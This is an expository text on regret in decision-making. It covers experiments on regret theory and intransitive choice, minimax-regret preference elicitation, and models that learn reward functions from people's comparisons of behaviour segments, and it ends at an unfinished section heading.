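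Now let one step of the sequence be the unit of utility and set Q(1) = 1. To trace the rest of Q, the computer offered a choice between x₄ with probability p and x₀ otherwise, and x₃ with probability p and z otherwise. The first gamble is one step better with probability p, and the second is u(z) − u(x₀) steps better with probability 1 − p. Finding the z that makes the student indifferent therefore gives a point on the curve:

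Q(u(z) − u(x₀)) = p / (1 − p)

For example, when p is ¾, the right-hand side is 3. Someone who maximises expected utility would need z to be three steps above x₀ to make up for a one-step loss that is three times as likely. The students needed only 1.7 steps on average, so a difference of 1.7 steps counted as much as three separate one-step differences.

| Probability p | Steps needed under expected utility, p/(1 − p) | Steps the students needed on average | Weight of p in prospect theory |
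|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2/5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 3/5 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| 3/4 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 0.63 |

A curve of the form d^1.89 fits these averages. Bleichrodt and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with different amounts and probabilities, mixed in with the first measurement, and got a power of 1.73. Judged by the area under the curve, Q was convex for 37 students and concave for 4 in the first measurement, and convex for 41 and concave for 5 in the second.

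The group results were stable across the two measurements, but individual students' results were not. The correlation between a student's power in the first measurement and in the second was only 0.02, and for the curvature of the utility function it was −0.13. The method shows that students as a group deviated from expected utility in a particular direction, but it doesn't reliably identify which students deviated most.

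### The same answers without regret

The last column of the table gives a completely different explanation of the answers, based on the distorted probability weights of prospect theory. In that theory, people value each gamble separately. If the weight of p is w(p), a student who is indifferent in the second set of questions must satisfy

w(p) × 1 = (1 − w(p)) × (u(z) − u(x₀))

An average of 1.7 steps then gives w(¾) = 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, and an average of 0.55 steps gives w(¼) = 0.35. These are typical weights, so the students may have misjudged probabilities and felt no regret. The standard sequence can't separate the two explanations, because both the weights and Q cancel out there.

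Bleichrodt and colleagues included a question to separate the two explanations. With p = ½, regret theory predicts that z equals x₁, because each gamble is then ahead by one step half the time. Prospect theory predicts this only if w(½) is exactly one half, and it is usually lower. The average z was €30.70 against €32.20 for x₁ in the first measurement, and €25.90 against €26.70 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the researchers had already dropped seven students because their two amounts were too far apart, along with four more from the first measurement only, so the remaining answers were bound to fit regret theory better. Prospect theory with w(½) = 0.47 would also explain the averages. The result is therefore weak evidence for regret, and cycles would be much better evidence because prospect theory cannot produce them.

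### Gambles built for one person

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, looked for those cycles. They measured the standard sequence and Q for each of 54 students in Rotterdam, then used each student's own sequence to build 14 sets of three gambles. One set looked like this, with the group's average amounts in brackets and a probability of one third for each state:

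| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ (€76) | x₄ (€76) | x₂ (€46) |
| B | x₂ (€46) | x₅ (€90) | x₃ (€61) |
| C | x₃ (€61) | x₃ (€61) | x₄ (€76) |

If x₀ counts as 0 and each step as 1, every gamble adds up to 10 steps, so all three have the same expected utility and someone who maximises it is indifferent between them. A is two steps ahead of B in the first state and one step behind in each of the others. If Q(d) = d^1.5, the two-step gain counts 2.83 and the two one-step losses count 2 in total, so the person prefers A to B. B is two steps ahead of C in the second state and one behind in each of the others, so the person prefers B to C. C is two steps ahead of A in the third state and one behind in each of the others, so the person prefers C to A.

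Any convex Q leads to this *regret cycle*, and any concave Q leads to the reverse cycle. Picking whichever gamble is more likely to pay more also leads to the reverse cycle, because the preferred gamble in each pair of the regret cycle pays less in two of the three states.

It matters that the steps are equal in the student's own utility rather than in money. Baillon and colleagues give the example of someone whose utility for money is slightly curved, with a power of 0.8, and whose Q is almost straight, with a power of 1.05. This person would show no cycle if the amounts were equally spaced in money, but would show one if they were equally spaced in the person's own utility.

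Six of the 14 sets of gambles also test a theory that does not involve regret, Loomes's *perceived relative argument model* (2010). In this model, people compare how much better each gamble can be with how likely it is to be better, and pay extra attention to the larger advantage. B is better than A in twice as many states as A is better than B, but A's advantage is twice as large. The model raises the ratio of advantages to a power α. If α is above 1, 2^α is greater than the 2-to-1 ratio of states favoring B, so the model predicts that people choose A.

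Baillon and colleagues also count Fishburn's theory among those that predict the regret cycle, but it does so only if people apply it state by state. If they treat A, B and C as independent lotteries, as in Fishburn's original formula, then φ = d^1.5 ranks B first, C second and A last, with no cycle.

### Few cycles, and in both directions

The researchers excluded four students whose repeated answers suggested confusion. Of the remaining 50 students, 35 had a convex Q and 15 had a concave one, and the pooled data gave a power of 1.67. This replicated the Barcelona finding in a new group, but the regret cycles it predicts hardly occurred.

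| Who is choosing | Regret cycle | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated regret-averse people with plausible errors | 23–79% | 0–15% |
| People who toss a coin for every answer | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| The 50 students, average of 14 sets | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| The 50 students, gambles A, B and C above | 6% | 4% |

The students made fewer cycles than they would have by choosing at random, and the cycle that regret predicts was slightly less common than its reverse. Baillon and colleagues could also reject the weaker hypothesis that most students made each of the three choices in the predicted cycle, which allows for some students failing to complete it by mistake.

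The detailed results showed some sign of regret. Across all students, a more convex Q was not associated with more regret cycles. But among students whose Q differed significantly from a straight line, those with a more convex Q had more regret cycles, and those with a more concave Q had more reverse cycles. A higher α was also associated with more cycles, as Loomes's model predicts. But the students for whom the theories most clearly predicted cycles had no more than three each. Regret may push some people's choices slightly towards a cycle, but usually not far enough to create one.

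These results bear on theories in which people weigh every difference in every state, so they are not evidence against Tversky's rule that people ignore small differences.

### Could errors have hidden the cycles?

Each question in the trade-off method uses the previous answer, so a mistake can affect later answers. If a student overstates x₁, all later amounts shift upwards, but x₂ is still one true step above the x₁ that the student saw. The mistake distorts only the gap between x₀ and x₁, and gambles A, B and C don't use either amount.

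A mistake in one of the gaps they do use is more serious. Suppose the gap between x₄ and x₅ is really one and a half steps. In the comparison of A with B, the losses then total 1.5^1.5 + 1, or 2.84, against a gain of 2.83, so A is no longer preferred. Mistakes of nearly this size were common. When the computer measured x₁ twice, the two results typically differed by €4.80, more than a third of the average first step. The students also repeated some of their choices between the tailor-made gambles, and they chose the same way both times in only 73 per cent of cases.

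To see whether errors could explain the missing cycles, Baillon and colleagues simulated 120,000 regret-averse people who made mistakes at every stage, including when their own sequences were measured. Whatever the size and kind of mistakes, at least a quarter of the simulated answer patterns were cycles, and in nearly every version of the simulation most of those were regret cycles. Poor measurement alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low rate of 4 per cent. However, the simulation assumes that the measured convexity comes from regret, which is the point in dispute.

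Students could also have distorted the sequence on purpose by overstating x₁, because a higher x₁ makes the later gambles pay more and some choices counted for real money. But a student who did this would have given a higher x₁ the second time, after seeing how the questions worked, and neither experiment found a significant increase.

Near-ties are a reasonable worry in any test like this, because the three gambles are equally good under expected utility and a preference of 2.83 to 2 may be too weak to guide anyone's choice. But guessing would have produced cycles in 25 per cent of the patterns, and only 10 per cent of the students had a cycle for A, B and C. The group was still close to evenly split on every question, with 54 per cent choosing A over B, 50 per cent B over C, and 42 per cent C over A. Most likely, many of the students had a ranking, and different students had different ones.

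*Event-splitting* is a problem for older evidence on regret. People tend to give an event more weight when they see it as two separate events, so a 40 per cent chance of winning looks better as two chances of 20 per cent. In 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden showed that this could explain almost all the earlier evidence for regret aversion. Both experiments with the trade-off method used the same number of events for the two gambles shown together. In the test for cycles, A appeared with its €76 split over two states against both B and C. Any extra weight would therefore make A more attractive in both questions, which can change its place in a ranking but can't create a cycle.

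The stages still differed in the number of possible payments per gamble. The students had two when the computer measured Q and three when it tested for cycles. In theory this doesn't matter, but Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that people may fall back on simple rules when a task is harder.

A later experiment casts doubt on the measured regret aversion. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2025), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, used the Barcelona design to test about 1,000 people with both money and health outcomes. The averages again seemed to support regret theory, but most individuals violated the theory's predictions for a convex Q. Both findings can hold because a minority with strongly convex curves can pull up the average. For example, if 60 people have a power of 0.9 and 40 have a power of 2.5, the average is 1.54 although most of the curves are concave.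 The results differed only slightly between money and health.

### One ranking without expected utility

The Rotterdam students did not follow expected utility, since their measured Q was not a straight line, but they rarely had cycles either. Prospect theory allows both. For gains, it orders the payments of a gamble from best to worst and gives each one a weight that depends on its place. When three payments are equally likely, the best gets w(⅓), the middle one w(⅔) − w(⅓), and the worst 1 − w(⅔). Baillon and colleagues fitted a formula from Tversky and Kahneman to each student's answers:

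w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The average γ was 0.72, which gives weights of 0.35, 0.23 and 0.42. Gamble A is then worth 4 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.23 + 2 × 0.42 = 3.16 steps, B is worth 3.28 and C is worth 3.35. Each gamble's value doesn't depend on the gamble it is compared with, so the person ranks C above B and B above A, and a cycle is impossible.

When the researchers used each student's weights and utilities to predict the choices between the tailor-made gambles, a larger difference in prospect-theory value made a choice significantly more likely. The convexity of Q and the α in Loomes's model did not predict individual choices. But the experiment is weaker evidence for prospect theory than against regret cycles. In the nine sets of gambles where prospect theory made clear predictions, the data ruled out that the predicted choice was always the most common one. Its weights also put A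 last among A, B and C, but 54 per cent of the students chose A over B and 58 per cent chose it over C.

In prospect theory, unlike in expected utility and regret theory, a state in which two gambles pay the same amount can affect which one a person prefers. Suppose gambles D and E have three equally likely states. D pays x₅ in the first state and x₀ in the second, E pays x₂ in both, and they pay the same amount in the third. In regret theory with Q(d) = d^1.5, the person prefers D whatever the third payment is, because a three-step gain counts 5.20 and a two-step loss 2.83. In prospect theory, the third payment affects the weights of the other two. If it is x₀, D is worth 1.75 steps and E is worth 1.16, so the person prefers D. If it is x₅, D is worth 2.90 and E is worth 3.05, so the person prefers E.

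An engineer could still give every complete gamble a score that matches this person's ranking. But no set of rewards for the separate amounts, averaged by probability, can fit both preferences. The first preference requires u(x₅) + u(x₀) to be greater than 2u(x₂), and the second requires it to be less.

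## Questions chosen to reduce worst-case regret

Some of the experiments described so far asked each person hundreds of questions. A computer that has to choose on a person's behalf may need far fewer, because it can often find the best option, or one nearly as good, with little information about the person's preferences. Under the minimax regret rule, it stops asking questions once the worst mistake it could still make is small. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) defines this regret in terms of the computer's uncertainty about the user's utility function, not the user's feelings.

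### The largest loss still possible

Let W be the set of weights that fit a person's answers so far, and let v_w(x) be the value of option x under the weights w. Three definitions build on each other:

pairwise regret: PR(x,y) = the largest value of v_w(y) − v_w(x) over all w in W

maximum regret: MR(x) = the largest PR(x,y) over all available options y

minimax regret: MMR = the smallest MR(x) over all available options x

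Pairwise regret is the most the person could lose by getting x instead of y. The computer recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is zero, the option is best under every w in W, and more questions can't improve the choice. An engineer can also have the computer stop asking questions once the regret falls below some tolerance.

Suppose three options have these scores on two criteria: A (10,0), B (0,10) and C (6,6). The person values an option at w × (first score) + (1 − w) × (second score), where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. A is then worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and C is worth 6 whatever w is. If the computer picks A and w is 0, the person gets 0 instead of the 10 from B, so A has a maximum regret of 10. By symmetry, B's maximum regret is also 10. C's is only 4, because the best option is never worth more than 10, so the computer provisionally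 picks C.

The computer then asks whether the person prefers C to A. If they do, 10w is at most 6, so w is at most 0.6. Although this answer favours C, the computer switches to B. At w = 0.6, B is worth 4 and the other two are worth 6, so B can fall at most 2 short of the best option, whereas C would fall 4 short if w were 0. The computer next asks about B and C. If the person prefers C again, w is at least 0.4, and C is the best option for every remaining w.

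| Possible w | Maximum regret of A | Maximum regret of B | Maximum regret of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | C |
| 0 to 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | C |

The *maximin* rule is more cautious and picks the option whose worst possible value is highest. When w is at most 0.6, the worst values are 0 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so maximin still picks C, regardless of how much better B might have been.

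Minimax regret requires more than a ranking. Boutilier and colleagues point out that when outcomes are certain, a complete ranking identifies the best option but doesn't show how far any other option falls short. A computer that stops asking questions early therefore needs a utility function whose differences measure how much better one option is than another.

Boutilier and colleagues also acknowledge the old objection that an option the rule would never pick can change what it does pick. Suppose w is at most 0.6 and someone adds a fourth option, D (14,0). D has a maximum regret of 10, because it is worth nothing if w is 0. But at w = 0.6 it is worth 8.4, which raises the maximum regret of B from 2 to 4.4. The computer now picks C, with a maximum regret of 4, although the person has given no new information about how they compare B with C.

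### Unknown rewards in a sequence of decisions

Regan and Boutilier apply the rule to *Markov decision processes*, which consist of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. The computer is given everything except the rewards, for which it has only lower and upper bounds. For a policy f, let f(s,a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The value of the policy is the sum of r(s,a) × f(s,a) over all states and actions. The definitions of regret stay the same, except that policies replace options and the reward functions within the bounds replace the weights. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of 5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5, whichever of those reward functions is true.

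The computer can't check every reward function and policy, so it builds a list of bad cases. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the cases on the list, then searches for the reward function and rival policy under which this policy loses most. If that loss is larger than any on the list, it adds the new case and repeats both steps. An exact search was practical only for small problems, but an approximate search kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10 per cent.

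The computer narrows the bounds with *bound queries* of the form "Is r(s,a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint between the current bounds. A yes raises the lower bound to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. The question can take the form of a standard gamble, so people don't have to think in reward numbers, but the answers then give rewards only if the person's choices follow expected utility theory.

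Regan and Boutilier compare two strategies for deciding which reward to ask about. *Halve the largest gap* picks the reward with the widest interval. *Current solution* multiplies the width of each interval by how often the current policy, or the rival policy in the current policy's worst case, would collect that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product. Suppose one reward lies between 0 and 10, but neither policy collects it more than 0.1 times on average. Another lies between 4 and 6, and one of the policies collects it 3 times on average. *Halve the largest gap* asks about the first reward because its interval is wider. *Current solution* asks about the second because 2 × 3 is more than 10 × 0.1.

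### What simulated users can show

The experiments used simulated users instead of people. A program drew a true reward function at random and computed every answer from it. The first test used 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier combined each of the two strategies with each of the two rules for choosing a policy, minimax regret and maximin.

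Minimax regret with the current solution strategy did best. On average, it reduced maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. Its policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. Except at the beginning, it also beat the maximin procedures on worst-case value, the quantity they are designed to maximise, because its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

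The computer found these policies by asking up to eight questions about a few rewards and none about most of them. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width, compared with 15.6 per cent when the computer halved the largest gap. This saves effort, but the resulting policy is good for one task, and the neglected rewards could become important if the task changed.

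In the second test, the computer divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of about 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action. With maximin, the same strategy asked questions covering about 68 per cent of them.

These results show that the method is efficient when a respondent has a reward function and reports it without error. They can't show whether people have one, and bound queries can't detect its absence, because each question splits an interval in half and either answer leaves one of the halves. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would still produce a consistent set of reward functions and, after enough questions, a guarantee of zero regret. A person can contradict the model only by giving an answer that earlier answers rule out. Comparisons between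 whole courses of events allow such answers. Regan and Boutilier suggest these comparisons as a next step, though their aim is to help separate the reward for a step from the value of what it leads to.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested the approach with real users in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. They had 40 people look for student accommodation using a recommender system based on minimax regret, and studied how effective the system was and whether the users understood and accepted this decision rule.

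### When no weights fit

If C is (4,4) instead of (6,6) and the person still prefers C to both A and B, no weight fits their answers. Preferring C to A requires 10w to be at most 4, so w is at most 0.4. Preferring C to B requires 10(1 − w) to be at most 4, so w is at least 0.6. No w satisfies both, so W is empty. This is because the values of A and B always add up to 10, which makes at least one of them worth 5 or more, while C is worth only 4.

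If these answers are not mistakes, they rule out fixed weights on the two raw scores, but a single number can still fit them. For example, judging every option by the worse of its two scores gives A and B a value of 0 and C a value of 4. Fixed weights would also work if the engineer first took the square root of each score. C would then be worth 2, A 3.16w and B 3.16(1 − w), so any w between 0.37 and 0.63 would put C first. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) avoids the problem by attaching the weights to the ranks of the scores (worst, second worst and so on) instead of to the criteria. Minimax regret works with these weights too, and putting all the weight on the worst score gives the worse-score rule above.

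A computer that asks only questions that could reduce maximum regret may never detect that fixed weights misrepresent the person's preferences. At the start, C (4,4) has a maximum regret of 6 and the other two have 10, so the computer picks C and asks whether the person prefers it to A. They do, so w is at most 0.4. Under fixed weights, B is now worth at least 6, and neither A nor C can be worth more than 4. B's maximum regret is therefore zero, so the computer stops and recommends B, which this person likes no better than A and less than C. The zero-regret guarantee holds only if the weights are fixed. To test that assumption, the computer would also have to ask the person to compare B and C, even though fixed weights already imply an answer.

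### Contradictions treated as errors

People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) simulated users who had fixed weights but answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Minimax regret found the best of 1,000 options for 60 per cent of these users when there were three criteria, and for 28 per cent when there were six.

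Their own method starts with several thousand random sets of weights and counts how many of the user's answers would be mistakes under each set. It keeps the sets with the fewest mistakes and any with up to two more, and stops when the same option is best under every remaining set. With 4,000 sets, this found the best option for 97 to 100 per cent of the simulated users, but it needed about twice as many questions.

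The same tolerance can hide a person's preference for C (4,4). One of the person's two answers counts as a mistake if the weight is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, and both do if it is in between. The weights with the fewest mistakes are therefore those that most clearly favour A or B. The person may not see C at all, because Escamocher and colleagues suggest removing, before any questions are asked, every option that no weights would make best. They reason that a user's favourite option must be best under the user's true weights, which is correct only if the user has such weights.

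Other ways of handling contradictions have similar effects. Benabbou and colleagues describe NEMO-II, a method that discards the oldest answers when no weights fit, until some do. If the person first answered that they prefer C to A, discarding that answer leaves w at 0.6 or more, and A becomes the best option. NEMO-II can also switch to a more flexible model, which would be the better remedy here.

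The Bradley–Terry model treats the contradiction as randomness. Suppose each option's score is its weighted sum multiplied by a number β, which is larger for people who choose more reliably. C's leads over A and B are then β(4 − 10w) and β(4 − 10(1 − w)), which add up to −2β. Any positive β therefore makes at least one of the two answers less likely than a coin toss would, and makes the pair less likely than two coin tosses would. The best fit is β = 0, so the model represents a person who prefers C every time as someone who answers at random.

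Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, tolerate some contradictions but also let the computer build new features from logical conditions, such as a house buyer wanting a garden only if there are no parks nearby. In our example, the feature "both scores are at least 4" would allow a weighted sum to put C first. Like any feature added after the answers are collected, it could also be fitting mistakes in those answers.

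Repeating questions helps researchers tell whether the person made errors or the model doesn't fit. Suppose the person compares C with A five times and C with B five times, and prefers C every time. Even with the best-fitting weights, 5 of the 10 answers would have to be mistakes. If a person had fixed weights and made independent errors 10 per cent of the time, this would happen at most about once in 600 cases. The smallest number of mistakes that any set of weights requires is therefore a useful test of fixed weights, if researchers have some idea of how often people err. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) tests a different risk, which is assuming the wrong amount of noise. A minimax regret method that allows for noise performed only slightly worse under that wrong assumption, but this doesn't show what happens when the utility function has the wrong form.

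### From objectives to linear weights

All these methods need a list of criteria before they can be used to elicit weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way for people without technical training to turn a task description into a complete linear reward function.

First, the designers list what they want and keep asking why each item matters. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". They then choose a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

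The second step removes redundant measurements. The designers draw a graph of which variables affect which others and give each variable a penalty for selecting it. A variable counts as covered if the reward function includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total penalty that covers everything the designers care about. Replacing a variable with its causes can make fixed weights inadequate. For example, if passenger discomfort rises with the square of acceleration and acceleration replaces it in the reward function, a fixed weight on acceleration can't represent even a passenger who has a fixed weight on discomfort.

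In the third step, a person compares pairs of hypothetical outcomes. The computer constructs each pair so that the answer cuts the remaining region of possible weights through the middle. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and increasing precision by a given factor takes about the same number of additional questions each time.

Shi and Knox report no experiment and no data from people, so they provide no evidence that linear weights fit anyone's preferences. The closest experiments are in Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, where language models propose the features and a computer fits linear weights to comparisons of imagined outcomes. The tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling vehicles on a highway. The comparisons came from either a known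 reward function or a language model given a written description of the goals. For one goal in the insulin task, the fitted reward's ranking of outcomes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward's ranking, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. The fitted reward did worse in one of the highway tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave a study with people to future work, and consider it an open question whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

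Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the remaining region of weights is always free of conflict and that they never ask the same question twice. But this means that, as with bound queries, no answer can contradict the model. A study with people would need questions that can test the model, and Shi and Knox could easily add them because they construct the outcomes from scratch. For example, they could ask people to choose between (6,2) and (4,6), and then between (2,12) and (0,16). In both pairs, the first outcome is 2 points higher on the first criterion and 4 points lower on the second, so a person with fixed weights must answer both questions the same way. Someone who judges each outcome by its lower score would answer them differently, choosing (4,6) in the first pair and (2,12) in the second.

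## Comparing routes in a delivery game

Engineers who train robots and game-playing programs often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour instead of two finished outcomes. Each clip is a few steps long and usually stops before the task is over. The person says which clip is better, and a computer searches for the reward function that makes the answers most probable. This search requires an assumption about whether people judge only what happens in the clip or also where it leads. Different assumptions can produce different reward functions from the same answers.

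### Two readings of one question

Researchers call such a clip a *segment*, written σ. Most of them assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards for the steps shown:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Knox and colleagues propose segment regret instead. Let V*(s) be the largest total reward that is still obtainable from situation s onwards. If chance plays no part,

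regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return of σ + V*(end)]

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁)

The sum in square brackets is the best total still possible after the segment, so regret measures how much the segment's steps have lowered that total compared with the best behaviour.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is 3 steps away, so V*(start) = −3. One route takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away from it.

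| Route | Partial return | Steps still needed | Best total still possible | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the route towards the goal about 98 per cent of the time.

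When chance is involved, the regret model scores decisions by their expected results. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. For example, a lottery ticket that costs €1 and has a 10 per cent chance of paying €5 loses 50 cents on average, so the regret of buying it is 0.5 whether it wins or not. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a partial return of 4, and a clip of someone walking past the shop has a partial return of 0. If people compare partial return, they should prefer the winning clip 98 per cent of the time, but if they compare regret, they should prefer it only 38 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that their training and the design of the questions influence which they do.

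### The experiment

Knox and colleagues used a game to find out which model describes people better. The player drives a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin on a square adds $1 and a roadblock takes away $1. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the game. They designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to recognise but the best route from most squares would be hard to work out.

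The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants read the rules, practised on maps that each taught one or two of them, and drove two rounds on the map used in the experiment. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, choosing the one they preferred or answering "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also excluded anyone who did badly in a test of the rules or who preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

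Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward, they could check how well each model used it to predict the answers. They averaged the negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to each answer, so a lower score means a better fit. A coin toss would score 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and segment regret 0.57, so they typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 54 and 57 per cent respectively. Neither model could have come close to a perfect score of 0, because an answer of "same" always scores at least 0.69. Segment regret fits better, but it leaves much of the variation in the answers unexplained.

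A second check, which did not depend on the logistic formula, looked at pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were considering something that partial return leaves out.

The researchers then hid the reward from the computer and had it learn weights for six features of the game from the comparisons. They calculated the best way to drive under the learned weights and scored it by the true reward, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to scores above 0.9, though the regret model almost always did slightly better. The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce, with the regret model reaching 0.9 more often in batches of about 18 to 90 comparisons.

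This test gave partial return an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the route comparisons only to help that model. Without them, the model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

### What partial return cannot recover

The partial-return model needed this help because some rewards that lead to opposite behaviour predict the same answers. Suppose the computer adds 2 to the reward for every step. The totals of any two three-step segments both rise by 6, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the predicted answer. But a step that used to have a reward of −1 now has a reward of 1, so the van does best by driving around forever instead of making its delivery. To rule out such a reward, the computer needs pairs like the ones the researchers added, in which one segment ends early because the van has reached the destination or hit a sheep.

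Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify the best behaviour in two further cases. The first is when people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risk is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. With either prize, someone who compares partial returns ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so their answers don't show which action is better. Mistakes can help here, because people make fewer of them when the difference in return is large. The second case is when each segment is a single step. The discount on later rewards then doesn't affect the comparisons, although it can determine which behaviour is best.

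Segment regret has none of these gaps. Suppose people compare every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, and their answers follow the regret model. Any reward function that fits the answers perfectly then has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret exactly when every step in it is optimal. These segments rank above all others, so any reward function that reproduces the ranking must make the same actions optimal in each situation.

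This property, called *identifiability*, is a reason to want people to answer by regret, but it doesn't show that they do. It also concerns only the best behaviour. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but differ in how much worse they make the alternatives, so a computer could learn to drive perfectly without learning how much delay the person would accept to avoid a roadblock.

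### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people answer by regret and the computer assumes partial return, the computer learns something other than a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the *advantage* of each action:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, and a segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Both models add up one number per step and put the difference between two segments' totals into the same logistic formula. The computer estimates these numbers from the answers, but the formula does not determine whether they are rewards or advantages.

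In our example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. If we use these advantages as rewards, the van still drives straight to the goal, because any detour brings its total below 0. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards always preserves the optimal policies. It also makes learning easier, because the number for the next step already shows whether that step is right. This may explain why computers programmed with the partial return assumption often learn good behaviour even though the assumption describes people poorly.

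The mistake can still do harm, because the computer learns the advantages only approximately. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't rule out that every learned advantage is 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal would then earn 1.5 and a step away would earn −0.5, so the van could gain 1 each time it drove away and back, and would never arrive. Knox and colleagues find that the harm from such errors depends on how much reward the van can collect by going round in a loop.

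Even exact advantages are correct only for one map. If the goal moves from the west side of town to the east, each step still subtracts 1 from the reward, but the old advantages would send the van west. They describe what the person thinks the van should do on the original map, so the computer cannot apply them to other maps as if they described what the person wants.

### Separating goals from beliefs

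The regret model assumes that people know the best way to continue from every situation. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that this is often unrealistic, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people can't make well themselves. They assume that people compare *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return of σ = partial return of σ + V(end)

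V(end) is the total the person expects to follow the segment, and they may be wrong about it. If V equals the true V*, the game involves no chance, and both segments start in the same place, the model makes the same predictions as segment regret.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure. In a simple version, the robot is on the second square of a seven-square corridor, the treasure is on the seventh, and each step costs 1. Segment A goes one step left and segment B goes two steps right. Someone who knows that the corridor ends in a wall on the left expects 6 more steps after A and 3 more after B. The bootstrapped returns are −7 and −5, so this person prefers B. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears at the right-hand end expects only 1 more step after A. The bootstrapped returns are then −2 and −5, so this person prefers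 A.

Both people want to reach the treasure quickly. But if a computer models their choices with segment regret, and its model of the game includes the wall, it will explain the second person's choice by a large reward at the left end of the corridor. If it uses bootstrapped return instead, it can attribute the choice to the person's expectations and leave the reward unchanged. It can separate expectations from reward because V cancels out whenever two segments end in the same place, so those comparisons depend only on the reward.

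Marklund and Van Roy derive the model from two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, where the segment's effects on that future eventually fade. If both hold, some pair of functions r and V fits the comparisons, and in every pair that fits, r represents the person's preferences over whole futures. Fitting this model also recovers a suitable reward from people who compare partial return, since V can be zero everywhere. Fitting a model that assumes partial return does not generally recover one from people who compare bootstrapped return.

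This flexibility makes the model safer when engineers don't know how people interpret the question, but the computer also has to learn a value for every situation in which a segment can end. The theorem can't show that people have a scalar reward, because its first axiom assumes one.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

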